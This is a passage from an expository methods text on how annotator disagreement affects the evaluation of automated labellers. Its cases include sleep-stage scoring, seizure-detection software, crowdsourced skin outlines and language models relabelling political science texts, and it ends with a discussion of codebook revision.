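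Majority labels contain too little N1 because it so often comes second in the vote. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* gives twelve technologists' scorings of one 76-year-old patient. The technologists recorded an average of 78 minutes of N1, but the majority labels contain only 62. A labeller that assigned N1 as often as the average technologist would therefore appear to overuse it by 16 minutes when compared with the majority labels.

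*Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (Bakker, Ross and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Younes and colleagues (2016) of why technologists disagree. Two experienced technologists each scored 56 recordings from scratch, edited their own scorings months later, and also edited the output of an automated system. The six resulting versions all agreed on 66% of epochs. Younes and colleagues classed 82% of the epochs with disagreement as "equivocal" and attributed only a few to errors or to one technologist's bias. Equivocal epochs made up 3% of one recording and 76% of another.

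The design is clever because it combines a retest with a test of whether people accept someone else's answer, but it may overstate ambiguity. Bakker and colleagues describe the equivocal epochs as those where at least one technologist had changed an earlier stage or accepted a different one from the software. A technologist could also change a stage to correct a slip, or accept the software's stage out of too much trust in it. Magdy Younes also has a commercial interest in the field, as scientific founder of the company Cerebra, according to Sleep Review.

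### Unanimity depends on the number of annotators

Bakker and colleagues analysed 95 recordings from three earlier studies, with six, nine and twelve technologists. All the technologists agreed on 46%, 38% and 32% of epochs respectively. The decline closely followed a curve:

share of unanimous epochs (in %) = 98 × n^(−0.44)

where n is the number of technologists. The formula gives 72% for two people, 48% for five and 24% for twenty-four. An epoch that is unanimous in a panel of five may therefore be contested in a panel of twelve, and error rates on "unanimous items" are comparable only between panels of the same size.

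Bakker and colleagues conclude from the curve that 70% to 80% of epochs are ambiguous. That conclusion is too strong, because careless slips also break up unanimity as a panel grows. If every technologist slipped on 5% of clear epochs, twelve of them would be unanimous on only 54% of those epochs. But slips spread evenly over the night cannot fully explain the disagreement. To reduce agreement between two people to 72%, each would have to slip about 15% of the time, and then twelve people would be unanimous on about 14% of epochs, not 32%. The dissent must be concentrated on certain epochs, as it would be if those epochs were ambiguous or difficult.

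Other panels do not fit the curve. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023), ten people from seven centres scored 50 recordings and all agreed on 48% of epochs, while the formula predicts 36%. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (2026), three experts scored 28,291 epochs and reached a Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several annotators, of 0.93. Pairs of technologists in Bakker and colleagues' data averaged only 0.60 to 0.62 on the related Cohen's kappa. The 2026 study attributes its high agreement to strict adherence to the scoring manual, but three people who had learned the same unwritten habits would reach the same figure.

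A machine with a kappa of 0.70 would therefore look better than human compared with one panel and poor compared with another, so anyone certifying such software must first choose the human scorers. For a pilot certification programme, AASM assembled nine technologists and two physicians, who scored over 100 recordings from many institutions. The full *Autoscoring Certification Program*, announced for April 2026, also covers the rest of the scoring process.

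### Agreeing with at least one annotator

Bakker and colleagues also used a much more lenient test, in which the machine counts as right whenever at least one technologist chose the same stage. Their system, Somnolyzer, passed this test on 98% to 99% of epochs. They argue that every technologist was an expert, so any stage one of them chose is an acceptable reading. Somnolyzer is a Philips product, most of the team worked for the company, and the version they tested is now several years old.

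The test is weak because either answer passes on a contested yes-or-no item, where each has at least one annotator's support. If 68% of the items are contested, the share Bakker and colleagues found with twelve technologists, random guessing would pass on all of those and about half of the remaining 32%, or 84% of all items.

Sleep has five stages, so guessing among them at random would do much worse than that. But a program that narrowed every epoch down to two stages and picked one at random would also pass on about 84%, if those were the two stages people chose on the contested epochs. It would still be wrong on half the epochs that twelve experts found clear.

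The test also becomes easier to pass with each added annotator, who can add acceptable answers but not remove any. The results for N1 show how much easier it becomes. Each cell in the table gives two values of Cohen's kappa, first the technologists' average and then Somnolyzer's.

| Technologists in the panel | Compared with one other person | Compared with the majority of the others | Compared with any of the others |
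|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.32 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.32 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.94 / 0.97 |

Two technologists agree about N1 no better in the panel of twelve than in the panel of six. Yet the score in the "any of the others" column rises from 0.80 to 0.94 for the same kind of people doing the same task. A high score on this measure is hard to interpret without the human score beside it.

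The epochs where the machine matched no annotator are more useful than those where it matched at least one. If Somnolyzer matched no annotator on 1% of epochs in the twelve-person dataset, and the annotators were unanimous on all of those epochs, then it disagreed with the panel on about 3% of unanimous epochs. That rate is low, but it can't be worked out from the 99% figure alone because most epochs were contested.

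Somnolyzer also agreed with the majority vote of the other technologists more closely than the technologist being tested did, with an average kappa of 0.75 to 0.78 against 0.69. The comparison is fair in that the tested technologist has no vote. But Philips had trained the system on labels from thirty experts in eight laboratories, so it would have learned something like their average habit, whereas a technologist's personal habits count against them in every comparison. Somnolyzer's closer agreement with the majority doesn't mean that it reads a recording more accurately than the best technologist.

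A majority label also doesn't mean the same thing in every dataset. Against the six-person panel, Somnolyzer found 92% of the epochs that the majority had called N3, but only 60% of the epochs it labelled N3 had that label by majority vote. Against the twelve-person panel, the figures were 66% and 92%. The same software seemed to overuse N3, the deepest sleep stage, in the first dataset and underuse it in the second. Bakker and colleagues attribute most of this to differences in how people score N3, although the patients and recording equipment also differed.

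*Dreem Open Datasets* (2019) offers a compromise called Soft-Agreement. A label gets a full point if it has the most votes among the other annotators, and otherwise a fraction equal to its votes divided by the leading label's votes. A label that matches the lone dissenter in a 4 to 1 split therefore gets a quarter of a point. The labeller from the 100-item example agrees with at least one annotator on 97 items, and coin flips do so on 75. Their Soft-Agreement scores are about 89 and 62.5. The most popular label still gets a full point when it is wrong.

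The machine's uncertainty gives another way to divide the mismatches. *Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis on Multi-Scored Polysomnographies* (2021) looks at whether the experts were unanimous and whether an algorithm gave one stage or, when uncertain, two. On 63.3% of epochs the experts were unanimous and the algorithm gave one stage, which matched theirs 97.8% of the time. On another 19.1% the experts were unanimous but the algorithm gave two stages. One of the two was right on 95.0% of these epochs, but accuracy would be only 71.9% if the algorithm had to give a single stage, as in conventional scoring.

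The algorithm therefore disagreed with a unanimous panel on about 1.4% of all epochs with a certain label and on about 5.4% with an uncertain one. The epochs in the larger group were more likely clear but difficult for the algorithm than ambiguous, because the experts all agreed on the stage even where the algorithm rated two stages as plausible.

### Accepting a label with two votes out of six

Requiring two supporters rather than one makes the test stricter. In *An Approach for Determining the Reliability of Manual and Digital Scoring*, Gerardy, Kuna and colleagues (2023) worked with 70 recordings, six technologists and an automated system called Michele Sleep Scoring. They put the probability that two people would make the same random error on the same epoch below 5%, so they accept every stage that at least two technologists chose, even if it was a minority choice.

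When Gerardy and colleagues tested each technologist against the other five, average agreement rose from 80.8% under majority rule to 96.1% under the new rule. The automated system reached 90.0%, or 92.1% after a person had briefly edited its output. Technologists ranged from 89.8% to 98.5%, so the unedited system scored about the same as the lowest-scoring technologist. About 10% of the system's stages had too little support from the technologists, compared with about 4% of a typical technologist's. A gap of six percentage points between the machine and people therefore remains even under a rule designed to allow for ambiguous epochs, and machine errors are the obvious explanation.

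The probability argument deserves a closer look. Suppose that on a clear epoch each of six technologists has a 5% chance of making one specific error, such as calling N1 wake, and that they err independently. The chance that exactly two of them make it is

15 × 0.05² × 0.95⁴ = 0.031

where 15 is the number of possible pairs. So matching errors do occur on only about 3% of clear epochs. But this is the probability of a 4 to 2 split given that the epoch is clear, and a researcher looking at a 4 to 2 split needs the reverse, the probability that the epoch is clear given the split. That depends on how many equivocal epochs there are.

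If each technologist is equally likely to choose either of two stages on an equivocal epoch, six technologists will split 4 to 2, in either direction, 47% of the time. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 epochs.

| Equivocal epochs | 4 to 2 splits on equivocal epochs | 4 to 2 splits from two errors on clear epochs | Share of splits due to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 131 | 22 | 14% |
| 50 | 23 | 29 | 55% |

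The upper row uses the average share of equivocal epochs that Younes and colleagues reported, and the rule works fairly well there. In the lower row, where ambiguity is rare, more than half of the minority labels that the rule accepts are errors, even though the 3% figure is the same. A researcher who applies the sleep-scoring rule to a task with a clearer codebook could excuse many machine errors because two people made them too.

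The threshold of two also suits only a small panel. With twelve technologists and the same 5% error rate, at least two would make the specific error on 12% of clear epochs.

Shared training is a more serious problem. Two independent technologists would both make the specific error on 0.25% of clear epochs. If they had learned the same wrong habit from the same supervisor, they would make it together on 5%, twenty times as often. In all three of Bakker and colleagues' datasets, the pairs that agreed best came from the same sleep centre. The closest pair in the panel of twelve had a kappa of 0.78 with each other, but one of the two had only 0.64 with the consensus, lower than all but one of the others. Bakker and colleagues suggest that such pairs may share a bias from their centre's interpretation of the manual. If so, two votes from one centre are closer to one independent vote, and the rule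 is more likely to work with a panel whose members all come from different centres.

### Changing which experts vote

For rare labels, the choice of annotators can change what counts as the correct answer more than it changes the machine's measured performance. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) tests the Clarity software on 604 brain recordings from hospital patients. Electrographic status epilepticus is prolonged or repeated seizure activity, visible in the recording, that needs urgent treatment. Five experts read all the recordings and two more read 382 of them, all without information about the patients. Clarity comes from Ceribell, which also makes the recording headband and employs some of the researchers.

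The traditional reference standard in this field is agreement between at least two of three experts. Five experts can form ten groups of three, and the number of positive cases in the same 604 recordings ranged from 4 to 18 depending on the group, with a median of 10.

The experts evidently used different thresholds for marking a recording as positive. By the majority vote of all available experts, eight recordings were positive. One expert identified one of the eight and raised no false alarms, while another identified all eight but also marked 14% of the negative recordings as positive. When the second expert marks a recording as positive, a group that includes that expert needs only one more positive vote to label it positive.

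Removing the tested expert from the vote lowered the experts' median sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified, from 75% to 60%. The software had identified 87.5% of the eight positive cases, and its median sensitivity against the reduced panels was 100%. But the result that the software is more sensitive than the typical expert rests on very few patients. The reduced panels left between three and eight positive cases, so a single recording could change a sensitivity by 12 to 33 percentage points.

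There is much more evidence on false alarms, because almost all the recordings were negative. On 582 of the 604, at least 80% of the experts gave the same answer, but as with Krippendorff's alpha, a rare label makes raw agreement look good. Only two of the eight positive cases were among the 582, so the experts were substantially divided on the other six. Clarity caught both of the agreed positives and raised 28 false alarms on the 580 agreed negatives.

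Clarity raised 36 false alarms over the whole dataset, so the remaining eight came from the contested recordings. By subtraction, 22 recordings were contested, and the majority had called 16 of them negative. Clarity thus gave a false alarm on half of the contested negatives and 5% of the agreed ones. Its false alarm rate was higher where the experts were divided, but more than three quarters of its false alarms were on recordings where nearly all of them agreed.

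Expert disagreement could explain the eight, but it is a poor explanation for the 28. One expert may still have sided with the software on some of the 28, since a 4 to 1 split counted as high agreement. The human benchmark also suggests that expert disagreement doesn't fully explain the software's false positives. The typical expert marked 1.3% of negative recordings as positive, compared with 6.5% for the software, when judged against a majority that excluded the tested expert.

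Alsherbini and colleagues object to calling most of these alarms errors. Of the 36 recordings, three contained short seizures and 17 contained other highly epileptiform patterns, and at least one expert reported an abnormality in all but two. This is a reasonable argument that the alarms might be useful to a doctor. But the experts had to decide whether each recording met the written criteria for status epilepticus, and short seizures do not meet them. The alarms are still mismatches under those criteria, and they suggest that the software uses a lower threshold than most of the experts do.

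### When disagreement does not predict error

All these counts depend on the assumption that when people agree, the majority is probably right. In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs*, McNeil, Parks and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption directly and found that it failed on their task. Chronic graft-versus-host disease is a complication of stem-cell transplants that often affects the skin. The researchers recruited 291 people without relevant training through a phone app, showed them eight practice images, and asked them to outline the affected skin in photographs. One trained expert drew the reference outlines, and a dermatologist reviewed them.

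The researchers combined the outlines by majority vote, marking a pixel as affected if at least half of the people had marked it. Across 711 test images that contained affected skin, they found almost no relationship between how widely the individual estimates of the affected area varied and how far the area of the majority outline was from the expert's. The majority outline was about as likely to be accurate when people disagreed as when they agreed.

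Annotators can disagree widely and still produce an accurate majority outline if some mark too much and others too little, because their errors partly cancel out. They can also agree closely and be wrong if they all overlook the same faint patch. This second explanation fits some of the images, where two differently trained crowds both missed subtle changes that the expert had marked. In another case, three images showed the same area of skin from different angles. The majority outline agreed well with the expert's in two of them, but in the third the majority marked no affected skin.

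Adding people did not noticeably reduce the error. Crowds of 17 and of 32 to 35 people, given the same limited feedback, both had an error of about 11% of the skin area. Using only the five people who had done best on images with known answers reduced the error to 9%.

The result does not make vote splits useless elsewhere, because sleep technologists know their task far better than this crowd did and the reference outlines came mainly from a single expert. But it does show that when a machine disagrees with crowd labels, the crowd may be wrong. An automated labeller that marked one of those faint patches would have disagreed with a nearly unanimous crowd, and the first table in this section would have counted the mark among the clearest machine errors. Before relying on the unanimous row, a researcher needs a sample of unanimous items that someone better qualified has checked.

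## Language models and people labelling the same texts

More human votes cannot settle whether a contested item is ambiguous or merely difficult. Language models can supply a different kind of vote. They work from the same written codebook, their labels aren't affected by fatigue, and a researcher can afford to have a dozen of them label every item. If the items that divide the human annotators also divide the models, the cause is probably in the items or the codebook rather than in any one labeller.

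### Fourteen political science studies labelled again

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared labels from language models and people on texts from 14 published political science studies that sort texts into categories. Thirteen of the studies came from leading journals. The other, a study of whether speeches at the United Nations present climate change as a security threat, was a deliberately hard case. The researchers took one concept and 100 randomly chosen texts from each study. Each text needed a yes or no answer to a question such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent or whether a survey answer is about taxes.

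People and models used the same codebook for each study. Few of the original studies had published their codebooks, so the three researchers, who are doctoral students, reconstructed them from the articles with help from GPT-5.5. The researchers and thirteen language models released between May 2024 and April 2026 each labelled all 1,400 texts. The researchers did not train for the task or discuss hard cases, because the models' instructions would not have included anything they agreed on in conversation. Another 165 people, all crowd workers, each labelled 20 texts from one study, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least.

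Krippendorff's alpha among the three researchers ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament to 0.87 for attacks on an opponent. Nakamura and colleagues split the studies at an alpha of 0.4 into two groups of seven.

| | Higher-agreement studies | Lower-agreement studies |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the three researchers | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Average alpha between a model and a researcher, for every model except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

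Twelve of the thirteen models agreed with the researchers roughly as well as the researchers agreed with each other, though the weakest of the twelve fell well short in the higher-agreement studies. Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did worse. On the texts that crowd workers labelled, their alpha with the researchers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models.

Matching the rate at which people agree with each other is an achievement only if they agree often. On the emotive rhetoric task, pairs of researchers gave the same label to 53% of the texts, so the three researchers split on 70 texts out of 100, compared with about 75 if they had tossed coins. A model that agrees with the researchers at the same 53% rate does little better than a coin toss.

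In three of the lower-agreement studies, alpha was below 0.4 even though pairs of researchers agreed on more than 85% of the texts, because "yes" was so rare. The average of 0.28 therefore mixes tasks that people could hardly do with tasks on which they mostly agreed.

In the lower-agreement studies, all twelve models agreed with the researchers more than the researchers agreed with each other. As with the sleep-scoring software Somnolyzer, this may only mean that the models follow the average reading more closely than any one person does.

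### Texts that divide people also divide models

To find out which texts produced the mismatches, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one researcher's labels and checked whether the other two researchers agreed on each text. They then measured how often the models matched the labels they had set aside. In the higher-agreement studies, the average model matched them on 89% of the texts that the other two researchers labelled alike and on 66% of the texts that those two labelled differently. In the lower-agreement studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

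When three people answer yes or no, a contested text always splits them 2 to 1. If the person set aside is the lone dissenter, the other two agree and the text counts as clear. It counts as ambiguous only if the person set aside belongs to the majority. So 66% and 65% are the rates at which the average model matched the majority label on contested texts. We can also estimate how the average model did on unanimous texts by removing the lone-dissenter cases from the "clear" group.

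| Studies | Texts | Number | Average model departs from the majority label | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher agreement | Unanimous | 565 | 7% | 37 |
| Higher agreement | Contested | 135 | 34% | 46 |
| Lower agreement | Unanimous | 440 | 10% | 44 |
| Lower agreement | Contested | 260 | 35% | 91 |

The estimates are rough because they apply averages across studies to the pooled texts. They confirm that a mismatch is several times as likely on a contested text, but they also put about 45% of the mismatches in the higher-agreement studies, and about a third in the lower-agreement ones, on texts that all three researchers labelled the same way. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity and not from errors specific to a model, but this doesn't account for the many mismatches on unanimously labelled texts. Some of those must come from the small,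 old models in the average, and some from the small human panel, since three people labelling pure toss-ups would all agree by chance on a quarter of them.

The models also disagree with each other more on contested texts. To measure this, the researchers use Gini impurity:

Gini = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of the 13 models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree, 0.14 when they vote 12 to 1, 0.26 at 11 to 2, and 0.50 at 7 to 6. In the higher-agreement studies, the average was 0.075 on unanimous texts and 0.250 on contested ones. In the lower-agreement studies, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239.

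An average near 0.25 is about what an 11 to 2 vote gives, so the models still mostly agree on texts that the researchers labelled differently. Two models picked at random disagree on 8% or 9% of the texts the researchers labelled unanimously and on 26% or 27% of those they disagreed on.

The pattern also holds for annotators other than these three. Nakamura and colleagues had the models label sentences from party manifestos for nostalgia, using the original study's codebook. The models' average Gini was 0.16 on sentences where the original annotators agreed and 0.30 where they disagreed. The crowd workers' average Gini was 0.24 on the texts where the models agreed most and 0.38 on those where the models agreed least.

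### Is it ambiguity or difficulty?

Nakamura and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that ambiguity in the texts and codebooks is the common cause. The overlap is evidence against carelessness and quirks of particular models as explanations, since neither would repeatedly affect the same texts, but it is not evidence against the texts being difficult.

Suppose no text is ambiguous but some are hard, and each person and model independently labels 77% of the hard ones correctly. The three researchers would split on about 53% of the hard texts and none of the easy ones. Where they split, a model would match the majority 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), as in the lower-agreement studies. As with the hurried and careful annotators of the dog photographs, the figure would be the same if each of these texts had two defensible readings and each person and model independently picked the more popular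 one 77% of the time.

The texts themselves provide better evidence, because more careful reading couldn't settle how to label some of them. In one contested speech, a delegate from the Maldives describes climate change as a threat to the country's existence. The codebook lists existential harm as a borderline case but doesn't say which label it should get. In the emotive rhetoric task, people had to decide whether a minister's routine thanks to another member of parliament counted as emotive.

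Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five specialists with doctorates, two for climate security and three for fiscal policy. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% of the time on those where the models agreed least. This is the study's strongest evidence for ambiguity, because specialists should be able to agree on texts that are difficult but not ambiguous. The comparison covers only two tasks, with ten high-agreement and ten low-agreement texts per task, and the specialists had to work from the reconstructed codebooks. A clearer codebook raised agreement on one other task, which also suggests that task was ambiguous.

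For the remaining tasks, the cause is unclear. The three researchers also wrote the codebooks and the hypotheses, so they had a stake in the results. In three studies they compared their labels with those of the original annotators, and found that they disagreed with them no more than with each other. That makes them a reasonable sample of attentive readers, but it doesn't show what labels a trained team would have agreed on after discussing its hard cases. The researchers expect such a team would have done better.

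### Models make the same mistakes

Thirteen models labelling the same texts tend to share errors, so their labels should not be counted as thirteen independent judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models that had answered the same multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore make a panel less varied.

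More recent tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models from two companies all failed six of 46 difficult science questions, and that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were typically confident when they shared a wrong answer. The sample is small, but the result is another reason not to treat agreement across companies as proof.

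Shared errors matter most when all the models contradict all the people. A count of 13 models to three people doesn't show that the people are wrong, because the models may have learned the same misconception from similar training data, just as technologists from one sleep centre may have learned the same habit. Shared habits can also hide ambiguity. If every model reads "Cheesehead" as a football nickname, the item will look clear.

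The Colombian questions also show that models can disagree where nothing is ambiguous. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The models therefore disagreed on at least 14% of the questions, although the answer key lists one correct answer for each.

### The alternative annotator test

A researcher deciding whether to replace annotators with a model may not need to know the cause of each mismatch. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose testing whether the model agrees with a group of annotators at least as well as one of the group's own members does.

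1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators chose the model's label, and how many chose the label of the person set aside.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model's count is at least as high as the person's, and the share on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
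4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

They recommend at least three annotators, and find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The automated labeller from the earlier example, which disagreed with the majority label on 20 of 100 items, has an average share of 0.93 across the five annotators, compared with 0.90 for the person. If the annotators are much alike, the labeller passes the test with an allowance of 0.1. Without an allowance it would fail, because a lead of 0.03 on 100 items could easily be due to chance.

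The allowance can also let a labeller pass despite plain errors. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 items, and a labeller gets ten of them wrong. Its share is 0.90 and each expert's is 1.00. With the suggested allowance of 0.2 for experts, the labeller beats all three and passes, although all ten mismatches are as clear as the "no" for the terrier. That may be acceptable if the labels are cheap, but a pass doesn't rule out many machine errors.

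When annotators disagree a lot, the test usually becomes harder to pass, because the noise hides any advantage the model has. With many categories it can become easier, because the person and the model often both match nobody, which counts as a tie. In one of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, crowd workers chose among 16 types of relationship between two words, and pairs of workers agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro just passed, though they matched the majority label on only 38% and 39% of the items. Passing meant only that they were acceptable substitutes for one of these workers, which is a low standard when the workers agree so rarely. Calderon and colleagues warn about this and ask researchers to report annotator agreement and to use a small allowance when it is low.

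A model can also pass by matching how often people use each label. In a dataset of summaries, human raters gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. An early Mistral model passed on factual consistency, apparently because its scores were similarly skewed. Other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time.

The test does not show whether a mismatch is an error. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with separate categories, the highest-scoring labeller possible is one that always outputs the majority label. A labeller therefore loses points when it gives the less popular of two defensible answers, and gains points when it repeats a mistake all the annotators share. Researchers can easily read too much into a pass. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a model judge against three graduate students on 120 questions. The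 judge beat two of the three, and the study concludes that its judgments "can be confidently relied on". The result supports only the claim that the judge could stand in for a typical student on that task.

### Several models or one uncertain model

Running one model takes fewer resources than running a dozen, and a researcher can still get some indication of its uncertainty by running it several times and checking whether the label changes. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether such changes point to contested texts by running seven open models ten times each on the same texts, with settings that let the output vary.

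| Model | Label changed at least once, unanimous texts | Label changed at least once, contested texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 2% |

The difference was statistically significant for only the top three. Changing the prompt worked better than repeating it. Across 64 versions of each prompt, with and without parts such as the definition or the classification rules, six of the seven models changed their labels more on contested texts than on others, with Mistral 7B again the exception.

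A model can give the same answer ten times to an ambiguous question because it settles on the same interpretation each time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds this with underspecified questions, where standard uncertainty scores were lower than on questions the model got wrong. Some models did better when asked to state their uncertainty in words. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that even when a model considers several interpretations, its answers may not show the ambiguity, because different interpretations can lead to the same answer. A model may also answer differently under two wordings that mean the same thing, so variation in its answers does not always indicate ambiguity.

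A model's uncertainty may be high because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that a model's errors are easier to predict from its uncertainty when there is separate information about whether the question is ambiguous. This information should help less if uncertainty already distinguished ambiguity from lack of knowledge. Training may make the problem worse for labelling tasks. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that developers optimise models to predict the majority label, which does little to make a model's output reflect a 3 to 2 split among annotators.

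A panel of models avoids part of this problem. If one model interprets the term as the football nickname and another as the wartime slur, each looks certain on its own, but comparing their answers reveals that the sentence has two readings. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which deals with medical questions, describes such panels as one way to separate uncertainty in the input from a model's lack of knowledge.

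However, the models have to differ. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted varied labels for transcripts of tutoring sessions. They first gave models the writings of individual experts and told them to imitate those experts, but this changed the labels very little. Labels varied much more when the models came from different companies. They also varied more than labels from several models from one company.

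He and colleagues then tested the signal on 825 utterances that two experts had labelled. Three models labelled each utterance, and the more they disagreed, the less often their majority label matched the experts' label. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence that disagreement among models identifies difficult cases. The result fits ambiguity equally well, because the experts had discussed their differences and settled on one label, so a model that chose another defensible label would count as wrong. The codebook was at least part of the problem. Experts labelled disputed utterances and explained their reasons, and a model rewrote the codebook accordingly. The models' F1 score on the ten most disputed labels then rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

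Disagreement among models is therefore a good way to choose which items people should look at, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend. It works better than one model's uncertainty, especially if the models come from different companies. But it misses items on which all the models share a mistake or a convention, so a review also needs a random sample of items on which the models agree.

### Conflicting labels for safety

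Models still disagree at a similar rate when there is hardly any codebook. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models judge whether chatbot replies about drugs and weapons were safe. The replies came from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset that provides labels but no detailed guidelines. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies, even when both models came from the same company. In the 14 political science studies, two randomly chosen models disagree on about 12% of all texts in the higher-agreement group and 15% in the lower-agreement group.

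The similar rates of disagreement may have different causes. Two models may disagree about whether a reply is safe because one missed a dangerous instruction, because nobody defined "safe", or because they weigh harms differently. Oesterling and colleagues try to separate such causes by inferring the rules each annotator seems to follow. They mark which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. A simple program then learns which concepts, alone or together, lead a given annotator to answer "unsafe". Comparing two annotators' rules shows what only one of them objects to.

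As a check, GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the learned rules showed the difference. Real differences are subtler than these. On BeaverTails, the rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of each model's labels, so they got at least 17% wrong. This error rate is about as large as the disagreement the rules are meant to explain, so a difference between two sets of rules could come from a poor fit.

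The method revealed more when applied to people. In a dataset of 350 conversations, each rated by 123 annotators, some annotators mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't specify whether that was enough. Clearer instructions could have prevented both kinds of disagreement.

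## Changing the instructions or the model to see what disappears

Researchers can test whether unclear instructions caused a disagreement by rewriting the codebook, keeping the model the same, and having people label the same items again. If disagreement falls, the codebook was the cause. Mismatches that disappear when only the model changes came from the model. Researchers can also leave both alone and give the annotators better evidence about the items. The table shows which of these changes should remove the mismatches on three of the earlier photographs.

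| Mismatch | Add a rule about wolves | Use a better model | Give annotators better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, on which the annotators split | Yes | No | No |
| Terrier, where only the labeller answers no | No | Yes | No |
| Malamute, which three annotators take for a wolf | No | No | Yes |

Real experiments are rarely this clean. A revised codebook usually contains new examples, and a picture of a malamute with its markings pointed out would teach a hard distinction rather than settle an open question. Agreement can also rise with practice, because people labeling an item a second time have already thought about it. A newer model may match the annotators on wolves only because it learned their habit from similar labels in its training data, in which case the mismatch would disappear even though the codebook is as vague as before.

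### A clearer codebook for Cold War documents

Nakamura and colleagues revised the codebook for one of their 14 political science studies. The texts come from American foreign policy discussions during Cold War crises, and annotators decide whether each is mainly about an adversary's domestic politics and resolve or about military matters. Many texts mix the two. When three researchers labelled the texts with the original codebook, alpha was 0.27. One of them wrote a more detailed version, all three labelled the same texts again, and alpha rose to 0.64. If the two labels stayed about as common as before, the average disagreement between pairs of researchers fell from about 36% of the texts to about 18%.

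Most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models may struggle to apply a longer codebook consistently. Since the same instructions helped people and stronger models, the new mismatches from these two models are better explained by the models than by the codebook.

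It is less clear what improved the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues describe clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But in their appendix the two versions have almost the same definition and rules, including the advice on mixed cases, and the main addition is four worked examples. One example, about whether the army's support will keep the Dominican dictator Trujillo in power, shows annotators that a text can discuss armed forces and still count as political. Either such examples produced most of the improvement, or the appendix prints the wrong version of the original codebook.

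The researchers may also have improved through practice, since they had seen every text before. A randomised experiment with crowd workers avoids this problem. Ten workers used the original codebook and twelve used the revised one to label the same 20 texts. Average Gini impurity fell from 0.42 to 0.29, which means pairs of workers disagreed on about 46% of the texts with the original codebook and 31% with the revised one. The fall was statistically significant, but the significance test treats the texts as the sample and ignores differences between workers. In groups this small, one or two careless workers could account for part of the gap.

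### Experts explain the cases that divide the models

A codebook with many labels has too many boundaries for experts to examine them all. He and colleagues used disagreement among models to choose which ones the experts should examine. Their codebook describes 29 things a mathematics tutor might do, such as asking a certain kind of question, and an utterance can also fit none of them. Two education experts wrote the first version in January 2026 and revised it until July. During that time they agreed on labels for 4,032 utterances, which He and colleagues used as the test set.

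For the experiment, six models from six companies applied the January version to another 6,595 utterances. He and colleagues measured the models' disagreement on each utterance as

D = −Σ p_c × log₂(p_c) / log₂(6)

where p_c is the share of the six models that chose label c. D is 0 when all six agree, 0.39 when they split 3 to 3 between two labels, and 1 when each chooses a different label. The experts then helped to revise the codebook in three ways:

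- **Checking.** A model proposed new wording based on the disputed utterances, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited it.
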